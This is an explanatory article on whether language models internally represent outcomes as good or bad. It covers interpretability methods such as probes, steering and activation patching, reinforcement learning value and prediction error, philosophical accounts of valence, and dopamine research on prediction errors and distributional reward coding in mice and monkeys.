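# Do Language Models Internally Represent Outcomes as Better or Worse?

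## What would count as an internal evaluation of an outcome?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models that their developers trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. To produce a reply, a model performs many calculations whose intermediate results the user never sees. Researchers can record these results, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups searched them for signals that represent an outcome, an option or the model's own progress as better or worse.

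The idea comes from reinforcement learning. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) explains that a reinforcement learning agent learns from reward signals in its environment, not from explicit demonstrations. Many reinforcement learning systems contain a value function, a component that engineers build to estimate future reward. Engineers don't build one into the language model that answers a user, so if the model has anything similar, it is a by-product of training and researchers have to search for it.

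Researchers looking for an internal evaluation of an outcome must first decide what would count as one. A model that has learned from a vast amount of writing about success, failure, pleasure and pain will almost certainly have internal signals *about* good and bad things, just as it has signals about cities and verbs. It is a stronger claim that a signal rates the model's own situation, and much of the difficulty of the subject is in distinguishing this kind of signal from the first.

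### Inside a language model

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text but not later ones, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the numbers at each position separately.

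An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. Each layer adds its output to the list it receives instead of overwriting it, and the running total is the residual stream. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains that anything an experimenter adds to the stream at one layer therefore carries forward to every later layer. After the final layer, the model converts the last activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program selects one token, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again.

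Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms an activation, and ordinary use doesn't change them. So if the model internally rates how an attempt is going, it must either store that rating in its activations, where later tokens can use it through attention, or recompute it from the text each time.

In pre-training, a language model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights after each batch of errors. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Developers may then use preference optimisation, for instance direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Williams (2026), in *Do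 bots feel bad?*, describes a hypothesis that pre-training teaches a model to represent many characters, or personas, because that helps it predict what people write. Under this hypothesis, post-training refines one of them, the helpful assistant, and biases the model towards playing it. If that is right, an internal rating of good and bad could come from the human writing used in pre-training, the rewards used in post-training, or both.

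### Reading activations and changing them

Most of the experiments assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the numbers of an activation. Multiplying the activation by this pattern, number by number, and adding up the products gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the recent popularity of this assumption and collect evidence for and against it. Sentiment, truthfulness and the latitude of places have directions in some models, but days of the week lie on a circle. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a direction has a definite meaning only for a given model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept.

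The definition can affect whether a search finds an internal evaluation. One case in the survey is a small model that other researchers trained on records of Othello games. A simple readout of which squares held black or white stones was only 62 to 75% accurate. When the experimenters relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The model already contained the information, but encoded it relative to the player. A search for "good" could fail in the same way if the model tracks "good for whoever is speaking".

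The readout in that case is a probe, a small predictor trained to recover a quantity from activations. To build a probe for success at a task, an experimenter runs a model on many problems, records the activation x at some point in each attempt, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b predicts the eventual result. The experimenter then tests the probe on problems not used in the fitting.

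High accuracy shows that the quantity is recoverable from the activations. It is easy to conclude more than that. A powerful enough probe may simply memorise its training labels, a worry that led Hewitt and Liang to introduce control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task pairs the inputs with arbitrary labels, so that only the probe itself can learn them. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still gives as the standard check:

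selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 90% on real labels and 85% on arbitrary ones provides very little evidence that the model represents what the real labels describe. The gap between the two scores is called selectivity. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that linear probes, the weighted sums just described, tend to have high selectivity and more complicated probes low selectivity, which is a good reason to prefer linear ones.

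Even a selective probe may detect information that the model does not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks can encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives a more recent example from Qwen3 14B. A linear readout could often recover which category a thing belonged to, but shifting the model's activations along the corresponding directions had only a weak effect on the words it predicted.

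Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the features a probe relies on differ from those that affect a model's answers. They took a probe for true and false answers in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and used a second network to break the model's activations into thousands of separate features. They ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The top of the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting features that appeared on both lists flipped between 13 and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. The probe's direction as a whole did influence the model, but a probe mixes information the model uses with information that is only correlated with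 it, and inspecting the probe's weights will not separate the two.

A probe meant to detect value can also succeed by detecting subject matter. If a model tends to pick mathematics problems over requests for insults, a probe that recognises mathematics will predict the model's choices rather well without reading any evaluation. One remedy is to train a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a program that represents what a passage is about and makes no choices between tasks. Subject matter alone can explain whatever accuracy the second probe achieves. Only the first probe's additional accuracy needs another explanation, and even that might reflect subject matter that the encoder represents badly.

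So experimenters also intervene on the model. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes the information that a probe has found and measures what happens to behaviour. Steering instead adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. The direction is often the mean activation over examples that show a concept, minus the mean over examples that do not. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will disrupt a model, so a steering result needs at least a comparison with random directions of the same size and a check that the output still makes sense. A clean result shows that later layers respond to the direction. Testing whether the model depends on the direction without steering requires removing it.

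Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt while replacing one activation, such as the one at a particular layer and token, with its saved counterpart. If the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Repeating this across layers and tokens maps where this information affects the prediction. The map omits information that the two prompts share, such as that both are English sentences about a location.

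The direction of copying also determines what patching tests. Copying an activation from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. Some models have backup components that take over when an experimenter disables the usual one. In one case Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component looked much less important than it was. Patching and steering work well together. *Negative Before Positive* (2026), a study of how models process positive and negative valence, uses patching to locate the layer that matters most and takes its steering directions from there.

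### Reward, value and prediction error

Reinforcement learning has exact definitions for several things that ordinary speech runs together. A reward, r, is the number that scores an outcome. A state, s, is the situation the agent is in. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it keeps acting in its present way:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | starting in s]

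E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The action value Q(s, a) is the same expectation for an agent that starts in s and takes action a first, so it rates one option in a situation, while V rates the situation as a whole. Both formulas use a single average, whereas distributional reinforcement learning keeps many predictions, some optimistic and some pessimistic.

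When the agent moves from state s to a new state s′ and receives reward r on the way, it can compare what it now expects with what it expected before. The difference is the prediction error, also called the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a model is working on a problem where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no discounting (γ = 1). Value is then the probability of success. The estimate starts at 0.4 and rises to 0.7 when the model finds a promising idea. It drops to 0.1 when that idea leads to a contradiction, and the model's final answer is wrong.

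| Event | Expected before | Expected or received after | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising idea | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| Contradiction | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Wrong answer | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The errors add up to −0.4, which is the final reward of 0 minus the first estimate of 0.4. The same subtraction gives the total for any such sequence, because each estimate in between is added once and subtracted once.

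The example also shows that value and prediction error can differ widely. The wrong answer is the worst event but produces the smallest error, because the estimated chance of success was already close to zero. When that estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the error is positive even though the attempt will still probably fail. If a signal inside a model responds to failure, an experimenter has to vary the outcome and the expectation separately to know whether the signal carries reward, value or surprise.

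A system trained by reward need not compute values. *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (Fox and Loewenstein, 2025) reviews a long debate over whether action values are explicitly represented. Critics have favoured policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's tendencies to act. An agent trained this way does not use values when it acts, but Fox and Loewenstein reply that the methods still need value in order to learn. So the value estimates that guided a language model's post-training may have existed only in the training software, with nothing like them in the finished model.

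### Three things called "value"

Papers on language models use the word "value", or words close to it, for at least three different quantities.

One kind of internal evaluation is the expected success of the current attempt. Jiang and co-authors, quoted by Williams, define value as "the likelihood that their ongoing strategy will achieve their goals". This corresponds closely to V in the example above, and concerns how a single course of action is going.

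A preference is a comparison between options, such as which of two tasks a model will take on. If the model's choices are consistent enough, a researcher can assign each option a number, its utility, such that options with higher numbers tend to be chosen. These utilities summarise the choices and need not correspond to anything inside the model. Williams draws on the philosopher Sripada's distinction between two claims about a common scale of value. The weaker claim is that an agent behaves *as if* it maximised a quantity on that scale. The stronger claim is that a representation of the quantity exists inside the agent and produces the choices. Behaviour alone can support the weaker claim, but however consistent the choices are, supporting the stronger one requires examining the agent's internal workings.

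Valence is the positive or negative quality of a state, which in people is its pleasantness or unpleasantness. Williams draws on the philosophical literature to list what a state would need to count as valence. It must have a sign and come in degrees. It must be occurring at the moment, like the pain of a stubbed toe, and not be a stored belief that stubbing one's toe hurts. The relevant conditions should trigger it without anyone asking for a report. Williams calls these requirements thin because many states unrelated to valence could satisfy them. The thicker requirements are that the state pushes towards more or less of something, that it is the system's own, and that it biases attention, memory and judgement as moods do in animals.

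The three quantities often rise and fall together, so they are easy to confuse, but they differ in some familiar cases. Williams imagines a cool-headed chess player who follows the state of the game closely but feels little pleasure or displeasure about it. People can grow anxious just as a goal comes within reach, and an addict may badly want something but hardly enjoy it. Similarly, a language model might be nearly certain to finish a dull data-entry job correctly but still choose another task over it.

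Researchers use the word "valence" in different senses. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, uses it for a signal in the brain that determines whether a thought stays or is replaced by another. The thought of walking upstairs to get a sweater can have positive valence in this sense even if the walk itself is not pleasant, because the thought includes being warm afterwards. Byrnes describes the signal as a mixture of a reward function and a value function. It is therefore closer to preference than to pleasantness, and a study that found such a signal in a model would not have found valence in Williams's sense.

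Something can also resemble valence while only being *about* it. A person can judge that 10,000 deaths are worse than 1,000 without feeling anything at the time, notice that a friend is upset, or act the part of someone in pain. These possibilities are especially important for language models, because predicting what an unhappy character will say next requires some representation of the unhappiness. We should therefore expect to find a direction that separates happy text from sad text, and finding one is weak evidence that anything is going well or badly for the model.

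### Testing for an evaluative representation

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluative representation as a representation of how favourable something is to the model in its current context, as opposed to a description of what the thing is like. For example, representing an ice cream as good is an evaluation, but representing it as cold is not. This definition covers all three quantities without determining which one is being represented.

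An evaluative representation should pass three tests. First, it should track what is favourable to the system, including for kinds of things not used to fit the probe. Second, it should change when the system's evaluation of the same thing changes. For example, a fourth bowl of ice cream is as cold as the first, but the person eating it wants it much less. Third, artificially raising or lowering the representation should change what the system does. Gilg and colleagues apply these tests to the choices that models make between tasks.

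Each test covers a weakness in the others. A signal could pass the tracking test only because it represents a description that happens to coincide with the model's preference, as in the mathematics problems. Testing whether the signal changes while the description stays fixed avoids this problem, but a change might show only that the model has registered a new context. Steering shows that a signal influences behaviour, but many directions do that without representing anything as better or worse. Passing all three tests is much stronger evidence than passing one, but it still isn't conclusive, since a signal for "what the instructions call for" could rank tasks in the order the model picks them, shift whenever the instructions shift, and drive the choice as well.

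Patrick Butlin, a philosopher at Eleos AI Research and a co-author of that study, has worked on what such a signal would need to count towards valenced experience. The slides of Butlin's talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* set out two conditions. The input condition is that a state tracks the goodness or badness of something. Butlin is wary of relying on it, because tracking goodness always involves tracking some descriptive property, and it is unclear whether that makes the state evaluative. Butlin puts more weight on the output condition, which requires the state to motivate an action that amounts to taking a stance on the thing. This can mean continuing or stopping an action, such as touching a bruise, pursuing or avoiding a state, such as the sight of a beautiful view, or approaching or withdrawing from a stimulus, such as a rearing cobra.

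Butlin contrasts evaluation with a person's habit of always turning left at a certain junction. The habit involves an internal state that causes an action, but turning left is neither for nor against the junction. For the same reason, a direction in a language model that only made it use more exclamation marks would not count as an evaluation.

Butlin argues that a network does not evaluate an input merely because it later receives a reward for its output. The reward changes the network's weights, but it comes too late to affect how the network processed that input. Post-training a language model by reinforcement learning ordinarily works like this. Rewards can affect processing, however, when they appear in the input itself. In algorithm distillation, which trains a model on the learning histories of other agents, the model can link earlier rewards in its context to earlier actions and act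 differently as a result.

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, has a value network that rates board positions the game might reach. These ratings make the program more or less likely to choose moves leading to those positions, which is pursuit and avoidance in a fairly literal sense. They do this during play, when the program receives no reward and is not learning, so the network is a reasonable candidate under both conditions. A deep Q network (DQN) is less promising. It maps an input to the values of the possible actions, with one output for each action (Moneta, Grossman and Schuck, 2024). These values evaluate the actions and guide behaviour, but Butlin compares them to feelings of motivation because they are the end product of evaluating the actions. Butlin also tentatively suggests that valenced experiences feed into further thought and do not cause actions directly.

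As the DQN shows, a signal in a language model could be an evaluation in every practical sense, and clearly affect the model's choices, but still be a poor candidate for valence.

### "This is good" or "more of this!"

Philosophers who agree that valence guides behaviour disagree about its content. *On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) sets out the two main positions and defends one of them. Evaluativists hold that valence represents value, so that a pleasant state has the content "this is good", in a form more like a magnitude than a sentence. Imperativists hold that valence is a command of a certain strength, "more of this!" or "less of this!". "This" may refer to a thing in the world, such as an approaching bear, or to the experience of seeing the bear. In Barlassina and Hayward's version, it refers to the whole experience, including the command, so the content becomes "less of me!".

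Imperativism is attractive because it directly explains why pain moves people to act. A command to do something motivates by itself, whereas a representation of badness might seem to motivate only when combined with a desire. Carruthers answers that an indirect link to action is enough, since valence can influence decisions, which produce intentions, which produce actions.

Carruthers also raises his own objections to the view that valence is a command. Fear of a bear directly triggers an urge to flee, separately from how bad the fear is, so a command about the bear would capture the urge rather than the badness. A command about one's own experience avoids this problem. But if valence underlies all decisions, this version implies that every decision aims at securing some experience for oneself, which is a strong and unflattering claim about human motives. It also requires a snail, which can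 learn from good and bad outcomes, to refer to its own experiences, although Carruthers concedes that a very primitive kind of reference might be enough. The strongest argument is that valence reliably carries information about what is good or bad for the organism, which is why it is useful in learning and choice. On leading theories of representation, valence therefore represents value, even if it is also a command.

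Experiments on language models are unlikely to decide between these views. If steering a direction upwards makes a model persist with its current approach, the direction could represent either "this is going well" or "carry on". Carruthers similarly argues that the final step of a human decision could be described as a competition among indicators of value or among commands, and that neither description has much advantage. Butlin notes in *Directive Content* (2020) that nobody has yet settled what makes a representation an instruction to act rather than a description of the act's value. The talk on valenced experience sets the dispute aside because people on both sides can accept the same functional conditions.

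A functional condition concerns what causes a state, what the state affects, and how it combines with other states. Williams defines functional valence this way, as a state that has the role of valence whether or not anyone consciously experiences it. Probes, steering and patching can provide evidence about whether a model has such a state, but they cannot show that being in it feels like anything. On many views, a being that can suffer must have states with this role, but having them may not be enough for suffering.

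Even the functional claim has to specify which role a state must play to count as valence. Human pleasure and pain have many causes and effects, and Williams points out that nobody knows which are essential to valence and which are accidents of human biology. Functional valence is easy to find if the definition requires only a few of them, but a definition that requires many could exclude any system without a body. Butlin lists consciousness as a separate requirement for valenced experience, and neither the input condition nor the output condition tests for it.

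## How do brains code good and bad outcomes?

Much of what neuroscientists know about how brains rate outcomes comes from studying cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. These cells are in the midbrain and send most of their output to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that is important for learning and motivation. Their firing follows the prediction error closely enough that the same equation describes both their firing and a reinforcement learning program. The match isn't perfect, and the mismatches have led to several theories of how brains might code good and bad differently.

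### Dopamine cells respond to surprise

In the classic experiments, as the Cognitive Neuroscience Society recounts, researchers implanted electrodes in a part of monkeys' brains with many dopamine cells. The cells fired when the monkeys were given fruit juice without warning. The researchers then trained the monkeys to expect juice after a light or a tone. With training, the cells began to fire at the signal and stopped responding to the juice, and if the juice failed to arrive, they fell quiet when it was due (Niv, Duff and Dayan, 2005, *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*).

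Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, interpreted the firing as an error in the prediction of reward. To see why, suppose that the juice is worth 1, that there is no discounting, and that the monkey cannot tell when the light will come on. The formula for prediction error then gives:

| Event | Reward | Expected after | Expected before | Prediction error | Firing |
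|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice without warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Light, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Juice after the light | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| No juice after the light | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Pause |

Most dopamine cells fire less for expected juice than for unexpected juice, so they do not signal reward itself. They also do not keep firing from the light until the juice, even though the monkey expects juice the whole time, so they do not signal value either.

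*Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (Schultz, 2010) reviews two stricter tests, which change what the animal expects while keeping the outcome the same. In the blocking test, the experimenter adds a new stimulus to a light that already predicts juice. The juice is no surprise, so the animal learns nothing about the new stimulus. When the experimenter later presents that stimulus alone and gives no juice, dopamine cells do not pause, even though juice has often followed it. If juice does come, they fire in a burst. In the conditioned inhibition test, juice follows the light alone but never the light together with another stimulus, so that stimulus comes to predict no juice. After this stimulus, a missing reward causes no pause, and juice causes a strong burst.

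### Little room to signal bad surprises

Dopamine cells fire slowly at rest, about two to four times a second. They signal a good surprise by firing faster and a bad one by firing more slowly, but their rate can't drop below zero, so it has less room to fall than to rise. Niv and colleagues cite recordings in which good surprises raised firing by about 270% and bad ones lowered it by about 55%. At those percentages, a cell that fires three times a second at rest would speed up to about 11 times a second or slow to about 1.4.

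The difference led to a dispute about what the cells signal. Fiorillo and colleagues had shown monkeys pictures that were followed by juice with a probability of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Once a monkey has learned these probabilities, its good and bad surprises should cancel out over many trials. Instead, average firing rose as the time of the reward approached, and rose most when the probability was 0.5. Fiorillo and colleagues suggested that the cells signalled uncertainty.

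Niv and colleagues showed that prediction errors could produce the same pattern if the cells compressed the bad ones. Suppose juice worth 1 comes with probability p, and the monkey's prediction has settled at p. The error is 1 − p when juice comes and −p when it doesn't. If the cells shrink bad errors by a factor d, their average response at the time of the reward is

p(1 − p) − d(1 − p)p = (1 − d)p(1 − p)

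Without compression, d is 1 and the average is zero. With d = 1/6, the value Niv and colleagues used in their simulations, the average is positive and largest at p = 0.5, as a signal of uncertainty would be. Compression also causes the climb before the reward, because learning passes each error back to earlier moments of later trials. Any single trial would have scattered positive and negative errors instead of a smooth climb. If a language model's response, averaged over many prompts, grows with uncertainty, researchers could likewise mistake unequally scaled good and bad surprises for a signal of uncertainty.

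Animals may learn as much from bad surprises as from good ones, even though the signal for bad ones is compressed. In the simulations, learning used the uncompressed errors because compressed ones would have made the predictions too high. Schultz points out that a pause in firing also has a duration, so measuring only how far firing drops can understate a bad surprise.

Some dopamine cells may also fire more for bad surprises. *Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward* (2023) describes cells in rats that fired more when an expected reward was missing and less when an unexpected one arrived, the reverse of the usual pattern. The rise in dopamine correlated with how the rats adjusted their behaviour to pursue the next reward.

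### Many predictions instead of one

In the standard theory, all dopamine cells share one prediction, the average future reward, so they should all signal the same error. AI researchers developed an alternative, distributional reinforcement learning, in which a system learns many predictions at once. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) proposed that brains do the same.

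The method changes ordinary learning in only one respect. Each cell has its own prediction V, and when a reward r arrives with no more to follow, the cell's error is δ = r − V. The cell then updates its prediction at one of two rates:

V rises by α⁺ × δ after a good surprise

V falls by α⁻ × |δ| after a bad surprise

Suppose the reward is 0 or 10 at even odds. A prediction stops drifting when the average rise equals the average fall, which happens when α⁺(10 − V) = α⁻V. Solving for V gives

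V = 10 × α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻)

The fraction is the good-surprise rate divided by the sum of the two rates. Cells with fractions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 settle at 2, 5 and 8. In the table below, each cell's two rates add up to 0.1.

| Share | α⁺ | α⁻ | Prediction settles at | Change after a reward of 10 | Change after a reward of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 2 | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
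| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 8 | +0.16 | −0.16 |

Now suppose the reward is always 5. Predictions below 5 rise and those above 5 fall, so all three cells end up at 5 whatever their rates. The average reward is 5 in both cases, but the predictions spread out only when the outcome is uncertain. With enough cells, the spread shows which rewards are possible and how likely each is.

Researchers call cells with high predictions optimistic and cells with low predictions pessimistic. The cell that predicts 8 is optimistic because its prediction is closer to the better of two outcomes that really happen, so "optimistic" here doesn't mean mistaken.

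The settling points in this example are expectiles, which generalise the average just as quantiles generalise the median. If the size of an update depended only on whether the surprise was good or bad, predictions would settle at quantiles instead. For example, a cell whose upward steps were three times as large as its downward steps would settle at the upper quartile, where bad surprises are three times as common as good ones.

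Learning the full distribution of rewards can help an artificial network even if it acts only on the average. In one simulation, Dabney and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward from a picture. Pictures of birds always led to a reward of 1, and pictures of dogs led to −1 or 3 at even odds. Because both averages are 1, a network that learned only averages did not learn to distinguish dogs from birds, while a network that learned distributions did. When the researchers changed the rule so that dogs always led to 3, the distributional network learned the new reward much faster than the other network. A network could therefore acquire a distributional code because it helps with learning, even if its behaviour doesn't need to take risk into account.

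### Testing the theory in mice and monkeys

Dabney and colleagues tested the theory on existing recordings from mice. In one task, six mice received liquid rewards chosen at random from seven sizes between 0.1 and 20 microlitres. For each of 40 dopamine cells, the researchers estimated the reversal point, the reward size at which the cell's response switches from below its resting firing rate to above it. The standard theory predicts the same reversal point for every cell, but some cells switched between the two smallest rewards and others between the two largest. When a mouse received 5 microlitres, 13 cells fired significantly above their resting rate and 10 fired significantly below it. Reversal points estimated from a random half of the trials predicted those from the other half (R = 0.58), so the differences between cells were not just noise.

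In another task, five other mice learned that three smells signalled a 10, 50 or 90% chance of a fixed reward. Under the theory, cells' predictions should differ most for the 50% smell. If the reward is worth 10, a cell with a share of 0.2 settles on predictions of about 0.3, 2 and 6.9 for the three smells, so it is pessimistic and responds to the 50% smell much as it does to the 10% one. A cell with a share of 0.8 settles on about 3.1, 8 and 9.7, so it is optimistic and its response to the 50% smell is closer to its response to the 90% one. Of 31 dopamine cells, 10 were significantly optimistic and 9 significantly pessimistic, when chance would produce about three of either kind. Neighbouring cells that probably supply the predictions to dopamine cells also varied in optimism.

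The theory also predicts that cells that weight good surprises more heavily should have higher reversal points. Dabney and colleagues measured how steeply each cell's firing changed above and below its reversal point, and used the two slopes to calculate the share of weight given to good surprises. The share averaged 0.48, so the population weighted good and bad surprises about equally. This is compatible with the compression that Niv and colleagues described, partly because the analysis left out the first 200 milliseconds, when every reward caused a burst. Across cells, the share correlated strongly with the reversal point (P = 8.1 × 10⁻⁵), and the correlation also held within the mouse that provided the most cells (P = 0.002).

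This correlation is the most important result, because simpler explanations can account for some of the other results. Random noise would not give a cell the same reversal point in both halves of the data. A fixed offset in each cell's firing would disappear when the researchers subtracted that cell's resting rate. An offset combined with a limit on how far firing can change produces repeatable differences in apparent reversal points, but it would make the correlation negative.

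The evidence is still limited. The researchers analysed only a few dozen cells, mostly from different sessions, so a mouse's general expectations could have changed between recordings. However, a mouse's licking in anticipation of a reward did not predict how optimistic a cell was. Cells may also differ for reasons unrelated to predicted reward. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* (Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) found that single dopamine cells carry information about behaviour as well as reward, and that distributional coding depends on which part of the striatum a cell projects to.

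Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, looked for the same pattern in two macaques choosing between pictures that stood for different probabilities of reward. They recorded 213 cells in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in decisions, and analysed the 41 that signalled prediction errors. Here the reversal point is the reward probability at which a cell's firing crosses its own average. A cell's reversal point, measured when the monkey chose, correlated with its asymmetry between good and bad surprises, measured when the outcome arrived (R = 0.41, P = 0.0079). Each measure therefore accounts for about 17% of the variation in the other. Both measures were noisy, so the true relationship may be stronger.

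A cell that responded to the look of a particular picture could have appeared optimistic, much as a probe that detects mathematics could appear to detect preference. Muller and colleagues could check for this because two different pictures represented each probability. Cells' reversal points for one set of pictures predicted their reversal points for the other (R = 0.41). Two other prefrontal regions showed no consistent differences between cells, but too few cells there signalled prediction errors to tell whether such differences exist.

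A cell could respond more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones and still update its prediction equally after both, so different slopes do not prove different learning rates. To test for different learning rates, Muller and colleagues used a task in which the value of each picture changed every five to nine trials. If an optimistic cell learns quickly from good surprises, its response to a second good surprise should be much smaller than its response to the first. They fitted four models to 94 cells, and the best one allowed both the slopes and the learning rates to differ between good and bad surprises. A cell's learning asymmetry in half of the data predicted its asymmetry in the other half (R = 0.62). These results are more direct evidence for the proposed mechanism than the mouse study could provide.

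### Opposed cells in the striatum

If dopamine cells teach other cells a distribution, that distribution should also be present in the striatum. Most of the striatum's cells belong to two classes, D1 and D2, named after the dopamine receptors they carry. Rises in dopamine strengthen the inputs to D1 cells, and dips strengthen the inputs to D2 cells. In *Differential coding of reward and movement information*, Shin, Kim and Jung (2018) had already found that D1 cells in mice tend to fire more as reward value increases, while D2 cells tend to fire less.

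Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, argue that D1 cells represent the better outcomes in the distribution and D2 cells the worse ones. They trained mice on smells that led to nothing, to exactly 4 microlitres of water, or to either 2 or 6 microlitres with equal probability. The mice licked equally in anticipation of the certain and the uncertain reward, so a difference in brain activity between the two would not simply reflect a preference or a movement. Two smells stood for each outcome, so the researchers could separate the effect of the reward from that of the smell.

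Lowet and colleagues recorded 13,997 cells from 12 mice, according to the study's preprint. The main pattern in the cells' activity distinguished reward from no reward, and another distinguished certain from uncertain reward. The researchers trained a readout to tell a smell that predicted a certain reward from one that predicted an uncertain reward, and it also worked above chance on the other pair of smells. The information was spread over many cells, and fewer individual cells than expected tracked the variance of the reward.

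Before training five mice, the researchers destroyed dopamine cells that supply one side of the striatum. Activity on that side still distinguished reward from no reward, but the difference between certain and uncertain rewards became weaker. This suggests that dopamine matters more for learning the spread of possible rewards than their average, although some dopamine cells survived and the intact side may have passed on information about the average.

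To test the division of labour, the researchers recorded 945 D1 cells and 1,106 D2 cells separately. In the earlier calculation, every cell's prediction settles at 4 for the certain reward. For the uncertain reward, the prediction settles at 5.2 in a cell with a share of 0.8 and at 2.8 in a cell with a share of 0.2. Optimistic cells' responses to the uncertain reward should therefore differ more from their responses to no reward than their responses to the certain reward do, while pessimistic cells should show the opposite pattern. D1 cells matched the optimistic prediction and D2 cells matched the pessimistic one. Switching each class on or off with light also changed the mice's licking roughly as the model predicted.

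D1 and D2 cells probably don't respond in equal and opposite ways. Daw, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning dynamically regulates stimulus discrimination of ventral striatal D1 receptor expressing neurons*, recorded both while mice learned which cues led to a reward. As the mice's behaviour distinguished the cues better, so did the D1 cells' activity, whereas the D2 cells' activity changed only modestly and independently of behaviour. Jaskir and Frank (2023), in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency*, offer another explanation for having opposed pathways. In their computer model, one pathway emphasises an action's history of good outcomes and the other its history of bad ones, and dopamine amplifies whichever is more useful in the current environment.

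### A curved scale of reward

Cells could differ in their optimism without having two learning rates. In many parts of the brain, responses level off as an input grows, and Louie (2022), in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, applies this idea to reward. Each cell first converts a reward R into a score between 0 and 1:

U(R) = Rⁿ / (σⁿ + Rⁿ)

It then learns the ordinary average of these scores, with a single learning rate. The constant σ is the reward that produces a score of one half. With n = 2, which is typical of the values researchers have fitted to neural data, the curve steepens at first and then flattens. When rewards are small compared with σ, an increase changes the score more than an equal decrease, so good surprises have more weight, while bad surprises have more weight when rewards are large.

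For a reward of 0 or 10 at even odds, the formula gives reversal points of about 1.9, 5.0 and 6.7 for cells with σ of 2, 7 and 20. If the reward is always 5, every cell's reversal point is 5. The pattern is almost the same as in the earlier example, even though every cell now has the same learning rate for good and bad surprises. Louie found that simulated cells with different values of σ differed in reversal point and asymmetry, and that the two were correlated, as Dabney and colleagues had reported. Louie's simulated learners also varied in their willingness to take risks, and a standard analysis wrongly attributed this to separate learning rates.

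Louie presents normalised coding as a way for brains to learn a distribution, so the disagreement is only about what happens inside each cell. Muller and colleagues' results from a learning task favour separate learning rates, but none of their four models included a curved scale of reward.

Changing the size of the rewards would distinguish the explanations more clearly. If every reward becomes ten times larger, cells with two learning rates move from 2, 5 and 8 to 20, 50 and 80. With the same values of σ as before, cells with a curved scale move to about 2, 7 and 19, all far below the new average of 50. The difference would disappear if σ grew with recent rewards, as Louie allows, and dopamine cells do adapt in this way. Schultz describes an experiment in which the larger of two equally likely rewards caused the same response even when its size varied tenfold between conditions. The cells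 behaved as if they divided each error by the standard deviation of the expected rewards. An experimenter would therefore have to measure the responses before the cells adapted.

### Separate systems for reward and punishment

All of these theories put outcomes on one scale, where a punishment is a negative reward. *Valence-partitioned learning signals drive choice behavior and phenomenal subjective experience in humans* (Sands, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) argues that this discards useful information, because opportunities and dangers often come from unrelated sources. In valence-partitioned learning, one system learns to predict rewards and another to predict punishments, each with its own prediction error.

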